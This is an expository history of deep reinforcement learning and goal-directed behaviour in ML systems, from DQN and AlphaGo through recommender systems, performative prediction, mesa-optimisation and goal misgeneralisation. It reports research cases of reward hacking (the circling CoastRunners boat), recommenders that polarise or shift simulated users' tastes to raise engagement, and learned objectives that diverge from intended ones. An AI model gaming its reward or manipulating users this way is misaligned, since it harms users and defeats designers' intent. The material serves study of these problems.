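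## Deep reinforcement learning and the return of the agent, 2013–2019

A network that plays a video game moves the player, so it helps determine the next screen it receives. Researchers had used reinforcement learning on such problems for decades, but rarely with large neural networks. In the early 1990s, a small network called TD-Gammon had learned to play backgammon better than any human. Attempts to repeat this in chess and Go were less successful. Theorists also showed that a neural network trained on its own estimates could diverge, with its errors growing instead of shrinking, and most researchers went back to linear functions.

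Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, transformed image recognition and then revived the idea. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, a system that used one design to learn seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. The team worked at DeepMind, a London start-up that Google bought soon afterwards.

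### A regression that produces its own labels

The network receives the last four frames of the game, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels. For every action the joystick allows, it outputs one number, $Q(s,a)$. This is an estimate of the total discounted score from now on if the player takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and plays as well as possible afterwards. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program takes the action with the highest number, or sometimes a random one. All actions are random at first, and the share falls to 10% over the first million frames.
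2. It stores what happened: the situation $s$, the action $a$, the change in score $r$ and the next situation $s'$.
3. It draws 32 such records at random from a memory of the latest million frames.
4. It adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to bring the network's estimates for those records closer to a target.

The last step is a regression with squared error:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\Big[\big(y-Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big],\qquad y=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a';\theta_{\text{old}})$$

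Here $\rho$ is the distribution of situations and actions in the training data, and $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the parameters from the previous round. Suppose the network's estimate for moving left is 2.0, the move earns 1 point, and the network's best estimate for the next screen is 1.5. With $\gamma=0.99$, the target is $1+0.99\times1.5=2.485$. If further training raises the estimate for the next screen to 2.0, the same stored record has a target of 2.98. In supervised learning, as Mnih and colleagues point out, the targets are fixed before learning begins, so a photograph labelled "cat" keeps its label however the network changes.

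The data depend on the network too. If moving left seems to be the best action, most new records will come from the left side of the screen, and if the estimates then shift to favour the right, the data will shift too. Mnih and colleagues warned that this feedback loop could trap the parameters in a poor solution or make them diverge. Experience replay, which trains the network on old records drawn at random, mixes the behaviour of many past versions of the network and breaks up runs of nearly identical screens. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely without it. So the system learned to act partly because its designers had made its experience more like the i.i.d. examples of supervised learning.

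The table gives average scores, except that the human figure is an expert's median after about two hours of practice on each game.

| Game | Random play | Best earlier reinforcement learner | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
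| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

The DQN beat the human expert on three games but did far worse on three others, which Mnih and colleagues attributed to those games requiring longer-range strategy. A 2015 version in *Nature* covered 49 games and scored more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. Each game still required a separate training run. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for one game could not play another well, and dates success across a set of 57 games to 2020.

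It is less clear whether a trained DQN has an internal goal. In Seaquest, a submarine game, Mnih and colleagues plotted the network's estimate of future score over 30 frames. The estimate jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as a torpedo was about to hit, and fell back once the enemy was gone. The program picks its actions by comparing such estimates, which the fitted greenhouse rule did not have. But the network does not predict the next screen, and its estimates combine what the game rewards with how the game works, so nobody could give it a new objective without retraining it. If somebody reversed the joystick's wires, the network would keep choosing the actions that used to score, much like the greenhouse rule with the heater connected backwards.

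### AlphaGo: the same network with a different objective

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can search through all the continuations. DeepMind's program AlphaGo used neural networks to narrow the search. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how one of these networks was trained in two stages, and comparing the stages provides a very clean test of the view of models as fitted functions.

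The first stage was ordinary classification. The input was a board position and the correct answer was the move that a strong human player had made there. A network with 13 layers learned from 30 million positions that people had played on an internet Go server. On positions held back from training, it picked the expert's move 57.0% of the time, when the best result from other groups was 44.4%. Write $p_\sigma(a\mid s)$ for the probability that the network with parameters $\sigma$ gives to move $a$ in position $s$. Each training step changes the parameters in the direction that makes the human's move more probable:

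$$\Delta\sigma\propto\frac{\partial\log p_\sigma(a\mid s)}{\partial\sigma}$$

For the second stage, Silver and colleagues copied the network, with the same layers and the same parameter values, and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. At the end of each game, the outcome $z$ was $+1$ for a win and $-1$ for a loss. The program then went back over the moves that the network had made:

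$$\Delta\rho\propto\frac{\partial\log p_\rho(a_t\mid s_t)}{\partial\rho}\,z_t$$

The second formula is the first one multiplied by the outcome, with $\rho$ now standing for the copy's parameters. The move $a_t$ is now the network's choice at step $t$ instead of a human's. After a win, training makes every move the network made in that game more probable, including blunders, and after a loss it makes them all less probable. Over many games, blunders occur more often in losses. If the network wins 60% of its games after one opening move and 40% after another, the average outcome is $+0.2$ for the first and $-0.2$ for the second, so training shifts probability from the second to the first.

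The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, although Pachi simulated 100,000 continuations before each move and the copy simulated none. The best earlier network trained only by supervised learning had won 11% against Pachi.

| | Original | Copy after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output | Position to move probabilities | Position to move probabilities |
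| Structure | 13 layers | The same 13 layers |
| Source of data | Games between people | Its own games |
| Training objective | Match the expert's move | Win the game |

The second stage changed the objective and the source of the data, but the original and the copy are both functions from positions to probabilities. Anyone who held that the original was only a fitted function had no grounds in the copy's form for describing it differently. Yet to predict the original's next move, it helps to ask what a typical expert would do, while for the copy it helps more to ask which move wins. Silver and colleagues described the second stage as adjusting the policy towards "the correct goal of winning games", where "goal" means the training objective. Nothing in the results shows whether the copy represents winning anywhere in its parameters or has just acquired a very large set of good habits.

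The complete program is an easier case because it had an internal goal in the plain sense of the term, which people had put there. AlphaGo also had a value network, which estimated the chance of winning from a position, and a search that played out possible continuations. At each point the search followed the move with the highest sum of its average evaluation so far and a bonus that shrank with each visit, much as Yahoo!'s algorithm gave a bonus to articles it had rarely shown. If engineers had reversed the sign of every evaluation, the same search would have looked for ways to lose. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

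AlphaGo combined learning to win with learning to predict. Its value network was a regression and needed independent training examples. When Silver and colleagues first trained it on whole human games, it memorised the outcomes, because successive positions differ by one stone and share a result. Its error was 0.19 on the training data and 0.37 on new games. They then generated 30 million games of self-play and trained it on a single position from each, after which the errors were 0.226 and 0.234. Within the search, the original network, trained to predict human moves, also worked better than the stronger copy trained to win. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because people consider a varied range of promising moves, while training to win favours a single best one.

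### A boat that went in circles

The reward in Go is simple to write down, since a player either wins or loses. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a less suitable reward, the score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the others, but players earn points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and trained a reinforcement learning system on it.

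The trained system found a lagoon where it could steer the boat in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the system still scored on average 20% more than human players.

The system had succeeded by the measure it was trained on. If finishing a course yields 40 targets, a boat that circles and collects three per loop passes that total on its fourteenth loop. DeepMind (2020) described the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to guide learning towards the real task, and noted that such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward assigns each position a value $\Phi$, such as the distance covered along the course in kilometres, and gives a move from $s$ to $s'$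 a reward of $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. With $\gamma=1$, going forward a kilometre adds 1 and going back a kilometre subtracts 1, so a full circle adds nothing.

The attributed goal here is to collect points, since an observer who assumed this would have predicted the boat's course much better than one who assumed it was trying to finish the race. This is not evidence that the network represented points as an objective, because a network that had merely learned to turn left at the right moments would circle in the same way. But people had trained a function whose behaviour made sense only as the pursuit of something they had not intended. Readers could check this by watching a short video, which they could not do for the arguments about superintelligence.

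### Machine goals in the vocabulary of machine learning

OpenAI's post referred readers to a longer treatment from June of that year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote for machine learning researchers. The first three people listed on the paper were the researchers who had advised Open Philanthropy in 2015. The paper argued that discussing accidents does not require extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents, and that such scenarios can lead to imprecise speculation. It defined an accident as a case where designers had one task in mind but the system they built produced harmful, unexpected results.

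Then they sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong, using an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- The designers may write down the wrong objective. The robot knocks over a vase because the objective counts only cleaning (a negative side effect), or it closes its eyes because it earns reward for seeing no mess (reward hacking).
- The right objective may cost too much to check often. The robot can't ask about every object on the floor whether somebody still wants it (scalable oversight).
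- The objective may be right but the learning goes wrong. The robot tries a wet mop on an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or takes habits from an office to a factory where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

None of these five problems requires the robot to want anything. The paper usually uses the term "objective function", which its readers knew from their own work. Amodei and colleagues shared Stuart Russell's concern about objectives that leave out something people care about, and the first remedy they proposed was an "impact regularizer". In ordinary machine learning, a regularizer is a penalty added to the loss to discourage needlessly complicated functions. Here it would discourage needless changes to the surroundings. A simple version penalises the distance $d(s_t,s_0)$ between the present state and the starting one. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that a robot trained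 on this would also resist changes that people made. A better version compares the present state with the one that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing, although "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also linked the argument to systems already in use. Suppose an advertising program shows popular advertisements in larger type. A brief burst of clicks enlarges an advertisement's type, which brings more clicks, and the advertisement can become permanently dominant. The designers meant clicks to measure usefulness, but their own system now produces the clicks. Bottou and colleagues had studied this kind of loop at Bing as a problem of causal inference. The paper lists it as one source of reward hacking, alongside the game-playing program that exploits a glitch.

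On this account, wrong objectives have general causes besides careless design. One is that a cleaning robot can observe cleanliness only through its camera. Another is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. For example, the amount of bleach a robot uses may be a fair measure of how much it cleans, but if it earns reward for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

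This translation made the subject respectable, but it placed the goal in the training objective, where machine learning researchers already looked for it. Even a correct objective does not determine what the trained network will pursue, and the five problems barely cover this.

### YouTube's recommender becomes an agent

Game-playing systems could practise millions of times in a simulator, but a video site has no simulator of its users. Chen, Beutel and colleagues nevertheless brought reinforcement learning to YouTube in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2018), which they presented at a conference in early 2019. They framed the task as building agents "to maximize each user's long term satisfaction with the system", whereas the task in the Netflix Prize had been to predict ratings.

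They set it up as a Markov decision process. The state is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from what the user has seen and done. The action is a video, out of millions. The reward reflects clicks and watching time, added up over the following 4 to 10 hours. Training uses REINFORCE, the same method as AlphaGo's second stage, with later reward in place of the result of the game. The difficulty is that the records come from earlier recommenders, which chose differently. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each update by a ratio:

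$$\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)}\,R_t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $\beta$ is an estimate of how often the old systems chose that video in that state, and $R_t$ is the later reward. The ratio is the same correction that engineers at Bing used to evaluate a proposed system.

In one simulation, item $i$ of ten has reward $i$, and the old policy shows it with probability $(11-i)/55$, so the worst item is shown most often. Without the correction, the learner ends up choosing each item in proportion to its reward times how often the old policy showed it. It picks items 5 and 6 most, at about 14% each, and the best item 4.5% of the time. With the correction, it learns to always choose the best item.

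YouTube shows a page of videos, so a policy that always chooses the same one is no use there. For a page of $K$ videos, a further factor, $K(1-\pi(a\mid s))^{K-1}$, therefore multiplies the update. With $K=16$, a good video to which the policy gives a probability of 0.001 gets an update nearly 16 times as large as it would without the factor. At a probability of 0.3, the factor is below 0.1, so the video gains little more and others can catch up.

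In live tests on YouTube's users, adding this factor raised the time people spent watching by 0.85%, while the number of videos they watched fell by 0.16%. An earlier test that added only the ratio had no clear effect on watching time, but people watched 0.53% more videos, and the share of suggestions from outside the most popular ranks nearly tripled. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the gains cannot be added together, because each improved system became the baseline for the next test. Both baselines already learned from later reward, so neither test measures what YouTube gained by moving from prediction to reinforcement learning.

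Chen and colleagues took the rise in videos watched as a sign that people were enjoying the site more. When the later test showed fewer videos watched but more watching time, they counted this as an improvement too. Either reading may be right, but they did not report satisfaction itself. Amodei and colleagues had described the same situation in their bleach example.

The system was also less of an agent than the framing suggests. An exact correction would include another ratio, $d_\pi(s_t)/d_\beta(s_t)$, because a new policy leads users into different states, and a ratio for every later recommendation. Chen and colleagues left these out because they make the estimates too erratic. The method in effect estimates which video would be best now if the old recommenders made all the later choices, which is a reasonable approximation while the new policy stays close to the old ones. *Session-Level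 Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) corrects for several steps instead of one, but still omits the correction for different states, which it says "cannot be computed in practice".

An engineer could still describe the YouTube model as a classifier. Chen and colleagues wrote that training amounts to a "weighted softmax". A softmax, the standard last layer of a classifier, turns scores into probabilities. The model learned to predict which video came next in a user's history, and examples counted for more if the user watched a lot afterward. Its output went to a separate ranking model before any user saw it.

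### Networks as geometry, curves and a misleading label

Well-known researchers went on describing learned models in the older way after AlphaGo. Perhaps the purest statement came from François Chollet, creator of the Keras library, who wrote in *The limitations of deep learning* (2017) that a deep network is "just" a chain of simple, continuous geometric transformations from one space to another. He compared training to uncrumpling a paper ball, with each layer making one small movement. He also warned readers that people habitually project intentions and beliefs onto things, so that a rock with a smiley face drawn on it seems happy.

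Chollet, writing about ability and understanding, argued that a network maps inputs to outputs reliably only near its training examples. For example, an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda can make it answer "gibbon". He concluded that deep learning could not achieve programming or long-term planning, however much data people supplied. That forecast failed, since networks now write large programs. His description of the networks has lasted much better, and a later edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, still calls deep learning models "long chains of geometric transformations". If that description fits both networks that could not program and networks that can, it does not show the limits of what networks can do, or whether they can have goals.

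His answer to AlphaGo, in *The future of deep learning*, was that most of its apparent intelligence came from the search that programmers had written by hand, with learning confined to specialised parts. This is right about where AlphaGo's explicit goal came from, but it does not explain how the policy network beat Pachi without any search.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who had won the Turing Award for work on reasoning with probabilities, supplied the phrase that people repeated most. "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting," he said in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018). He was complaining that curve fitting doesn't distinguish causes from effects. A falling barometer and a coming storm go together in the data, but no equation relating the two shows that the storm moves the barometer and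 not the reverse. Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) wrote that machine learning programs could not tell whether a crowing rooster makes the sun rise. Pearl wanted machines that could answer questions about interventions ("What if we ban cigarettes?") and about what would have happened otherwise.

He did not deny that machines could have goals. In the same interview he said there would "absolutely" be robots with free will, and discussed how people might recognise a robot capable of evil. He thought the first evidence of free will might come from football-playing robots telling each other "You should have done better."

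Pearl also said that all the machine learning work then visible ran "in diagnostic mode", labelling things as cats or tigers. This overlooked the DQN and AlphaGo. A system that tries an action and records what follows is intervening. If it could push a barometer's needle, it would learn that moving the needle doesn't bring a storm. What it learns this way covers only the actions it has tried and very similar ones, so Pearl still had reason to ask for a model that answers new causal questions. But "curve fitting" was an incomplete description of these systems, because they fitted curves to the results of their own experiments.

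Michael Jordan, who had compared artificial neurons to logistic regression in 2014, objected to the field's name in 2018. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, he wrote that the idea of a silicon intelligence rivaling our own entertains and frightens people, and "unfortunately, it distracts us" (excerpted in Equitable Growth's *We call them “AI”, but that confuses and distracts us*). In a passage that Digital Scholarship quotes, he argued that efforts to imitate human abilities had had limited success, and questioned whether such work was the best way to approach larger problems.

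Those larger problems concerned what Jordan called "inference-and-decision-making systems that involve machines, humans and the environment". YouTube's recommender, with its feedback loop, is one of these. Jordan could therefore object to the label and still take feedback loops very seriously, and his description of the systems that mattered gave decision-making as much weight as inference.

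## Agency found in systems trained to predict, 2018–2022

The builders of AlphaGo and YouTube's recommender deliberately trained systems to act, while most companies were still fitting predictors to their records and refitting them when the records changed. Between 2018 and 2022, several groups of researchers asked whether ordinary fitting could also produce a system that pursues a goal. Some found a goal in the procedure that selects a model, but no corresponding goal in the model itself. Others suspected that a large enough network could develop a goal internally.

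### Predictions that change the data

If a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a theory for such cases. They replaced the fixed distribution of supervised learning with a map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution of cases that appear once a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data that it brings about:

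$$\text{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for its own data, with those data held fixed:

$$\theta_{\text{PS}}=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Engineers who retrain a stable model on the data it produced get the same model back.

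A model can have one of the two properties without the other, even if it has only one parameter. This example adapts Perdomo and colleagues' biased coin to a bank, with invented numbers. Borrowers are either risky ($x=1$) or safe ($x=-1$). The model predicts that a borrower will miss a payment with probability $\tfrac12+\theta x$, and the bank charges more interest when this prediction is higher. The true probability is $\tfrac12+0.2x+0.2\,\theta x$, where the last term is the effect of the interest rate.

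Before the bank uses any model, 70% of risky borrowers miss a payment, so the first fit gives $\theta=0.2$. The bank adjusts its rates based on the model, and the figure rises to 74%. Repeated refitting gives 0.24, then 0.248, and the values approach 0.25. At 0.25, the model predicts exactly the share who miss a payment, 75%, but that share would be 70% without the model.

| $\theta$ | Prediction for risky borrowers | Actual rate | Expected squared error |
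|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (first fit) | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal model exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of borrower. The exaggeration adds some error, but the predictions also push the two kinds further apart, which makes them easier to predict. Retraining never reaches this model because each round treats the latest data as fixed. A procedure that tried whole models on the bank's customers and kept the one with the lowest error would move past 0.25 towards 0.333. More of the risky borrowers would then miss payments, even though the procedure had been set up only to predict.

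Retraining may also fail to settle. Suppose $\theta$ is the predicted probability of a jam on a certain road. If it is at least ½, drivers stay away and there is no jam, and if it is lower they all come and there is one. The best fit to the latest data is then 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. Perdomo and colleagues proved a condition that rules this out. Let $G(\theta)$ be the result of retraining on $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. Then

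$$\|G(\theta)-G(\theta')\|\le\varepsilon\,\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move when the parameters move by one unit, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes. If $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, each round of retraining brings any two starting points closer together, and the process converges to a single stable point. In the bank example, each round multiplies the distance to 0.25 by 0.2, so it shrinks from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. If $\varepsilon$ is small and the loss also responds only moderately to changes in the data, every stable point lies near every optimal one, so exaggeration gains little where people hardly react to predictions.

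*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the theory by letting the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits neural networks because two networks with different parameters can make the same predictions. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape the data and whose predictions no efficient test can tell from the true outcomes. An excellent accuracy record is therefore no evidence that a model leaves the outcomes unchanged.

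Guarantees about how well a model performs on new cases also had to be revised. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) proved bounds that hold when predictions affect the people in the sample, the wider population or both. In the worst case, the sample behaves as predicted while the population does the opposite. They found a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, and illustrated their bounds with data on people assigned to job training partly on the basis of predictions.

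A forecast changes nothing if nobody acts on it, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes too far in saying that every prediction about people is performative. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models do well on the data they induce, and notes that some of these algorithms try to anticipate how a model will change the data. Those algorithms choose a model partly by what it will do to people.

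### Incentives that the training procedure hides or reveals

A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its readers easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied when a learner does the second. They called an incentive present if some behaviour would raise the score, and hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent. They worried that a seemingly harmless change to the training procedure could cause a learner to start acting on a hidden incentive.

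They built two very small tests. In the supervised one, the learner consists of two numbers, $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$, which are its predictions of two random targets with mean zero. The intended answer is 0 for both. But whenever $\hat y_2$ exceeds 0.5, the first target loses all its randomness on the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error on the second target from 1 to 1.25, but lowers the expected squared error on the first target at the next step from $\sigma^2$, the target's variance, to 0. This reduces total error over time if $\sigma^2$ is greater than 0.25.

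The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. The reward in each round is:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by half a point and lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The learner has a discount factor of 0, so it is supposed to maximize only the current reward, which means defecting.

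Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning rates. It trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, and randomly varies the learning rates. With large populations, the learners now often failed, lowering their present score to raise a later one. Each learner still updated only on its present error, but those that happened to predict above 0.5, or to cooperate, made their own next steps easier, so they scored well and population-based training copied them.

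Even without an outer procedure, Q-learning, the method behind the DQN, failed the prisoner's dilemma in three of five runs, continuing to cooperate 80–90% of the time. The likely cause is a correlation in the data. When the learner mostly cooperates, most of its evidence about cooperating comes from rounds after it has cooperated, where the reward is 0, while its evidence about defecting comes largely from periods of defecting, where the reward is −0.5. Even a learner that considers only immediate reward can then rate cooperating at least as highly as defecting.

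The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner accepts a worse result now to make the next step easier, the benefit goes to whichever learner is placed there next, so the behaviour gives it no advantage in the outer procedure. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. With ten learners and a selection after every step, however, the learners still showed the unwanted behaviour, cooperating up to 20% of the time.

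Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where a small network predicted clicks and chose the top article. Showing a topic raised readers' interest in it, and readers who liked the top article came back more often. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the network accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further and changed the mix of readers faster. Usually only one type of reader was left after a few hundred steps. The researchers had built some shift into the simulated readers, so the result concerns only the extra shift that came from changing the training procedure. This extra shift appeared only above about 60% accuracy, and context swapping did not work here.

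None of this needs an internal goal. The supervised learner is a pair of numbers and the prisoner's dilemma player has a single parameter, so neither can represent an objective. The long-term end comes from the outer procedure that selects among learners. Companies that fit several click predictors and keep whichever retains the most customers in an A/B test are running a similar procedure by hand, and an engineer who inspected only the fitted model would miss it.

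### Recommenders that change simulated users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans objected that the learners in these experiments were unlike the reinforcement learning systems that companies were adopting. They simulated a recommender that makes 30 political recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user at first clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on their own side's, up to a probability of 0.75. This rule is a simplified version of findings from studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

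Thirty left-wing articles at a click rate of 0.4 would bring 12 clicks. If showing eight right-wing articles were enough to raise the rate to 0.75, those eight would bring 0.8 clicks and the other 22 recommendations would bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3. The trained recommender did something very similar. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to learn their preferences and the second quarter to show them mainly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. It then got more clicks because their preference had become stronger. It exploited every user in this way except the centrist.

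Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges to the best policy. Their experiment therefore shows that polarising users is the best policy in their small simulation, but not whether a large network choosing among millions of videos would learn it.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, wanted to predict such changes before a company deploys anything. In their simulation a user's taste is a direction on a circle, at first near 130 degrees. Users choose less randomly when their taste is near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender can earn more by moving them there. Carroll and colleagues compared a short-sighted recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. They valued the chosen items by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes,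 and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. The figures are averages over 1,000 simulated users:

| Recommender | By tastes at the time | By initial tastes | By tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

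Reinforcement learning produced the most engaged users, but what they chose would have had no value to them at the start. The short-sighted system shifted users in the same direction, but by less. The penalised system did well in the last two columns because its training objective included those measures, but it produced somewhat less engagement.

A real company cannot look up its users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a network to infer them from 7,500 records of ten choices each, and used it in place of the true simulated users. The network overestimated the total of the three measures for the unpenalised system, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, but still ranked the penalised system higher. This is encouraging for the method, though it assumes a known rule for how tastes turn into choices.

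Both studies show what a learner will do if users change in a certain way, but they can't show that real users change that way. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive, and wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. Real people's tastes also depend on their friends, their beliefs about the world and much else away from the site. Even an experiment on real users would record clicks rather than tastes, and researchers would need to estimate how the same people would have changed without the recommender. The 2023 version of Kasirzadeh and Evans's paper still lists separating natural change from tampering as an unsolved problem.

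### Mesa-optimisation: a goal that training might produce

In 2015 Jacob Steinhardt wrote that an AI's goal is nearly always hard-coded. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) described how that could stop being true. The paper calls a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Training is an optimiser because it searches through parameters. If training produces a network that itself runs a search, the network is a mesa-optimiser, and the objective of its search is its mesa-objective.

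A mesa-objective is an internal goal that guides a search. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish it from the behavioural objective, which is what the system appears to be optimising and so corresponds to an attributed goal. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the optimising was done by the person who designed it. The researchers consider image classifiers in general to be like the bottle cap, which agrees with the fitted-function picture, but they reject the assumption that all learned models must be like this.

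Why would training produce a search? Noughts and crosses needs only a few fixed rules. In chess nearly every position after the opening is new, and a program that looks ahead can deal with a position that no rule anticipated. Hubinger and colleagues put the point in a toy model. Training has a total effort $P$ to spend, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. The environment contains $N$ kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Building a network that can do $x$ bits of search for itself costs $f(x)$, and training spreads the remaining effort over all $N$ situations. The best choice is

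$$x^*=\arg\max_x\ \frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Suppose training has $P=10{,}000$ bits of optimization to divide among $N$ kinds of situation, and giving the network $x$ bits of its own search uses $f(x)=x^2$ of them, a function invented for illustration. The best amount of search is then $x^*=N/2$. With ten kinds of situation, the network's own search supplies 5 of about 1,000 bits available in each, and with a hundred, it supplies 50 of 125. A network that can work things out on the spot therefore becomes the better choice in varied surroundings.

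This argument is a sketch, and Hubinger and colleagues say that it rests on questionable simplifications. They also list reasons against it. Training improves a network in small steps, so it may never reach a search algorithm that is useless until most of it is in place. A limit on running time also favours ready-made rules over search.

If a mesa-optimiser arises, training checks only whether its outputs score well on the examples, and more than one objective can pass. In an example from the paper, a system is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody could tell which until it met a blue door. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of making the mesa-objective match the training objective "inner alignment", and the problem of getting the training objective right "outer alignment". The framework of *Concrete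 Problems in AI Safety* had concentrated on outer alignment.

In 2019 this was a hypothesis without a clear example. The paper offers theory instead of experiments because nobody could reliably inspect a network for a search, and because "optimiser" had no precise general definition. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner and colleagues, 2024) later provided partial evidence by studying Leela Chess Zero's network without its hand-written search. In positions with one clearly best line of play, the researchers could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal signals with 92% accuracy. So at least one trained network computes something about future moves before it chooses one, although looking along one good line is less than comparing many lines by a stored objective.

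### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced a real example similar to the red doors. They trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids monsters and pits, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the network still jumped over the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

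Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in contrast to a failure of capability, where the system flounders. Unlike the boat that went in circles, the CoinRun network had the right reward. Their other experiments varied the ambiguity:

- A mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, it went to the corner.
- A mouse learned to reach a yellow line. Offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials.
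- A character earned points for opening chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the network ignore it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the network to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reported correct behaviour from a system that trained with the coin always on the right but kept learning in the changed levels without any information about rewards.

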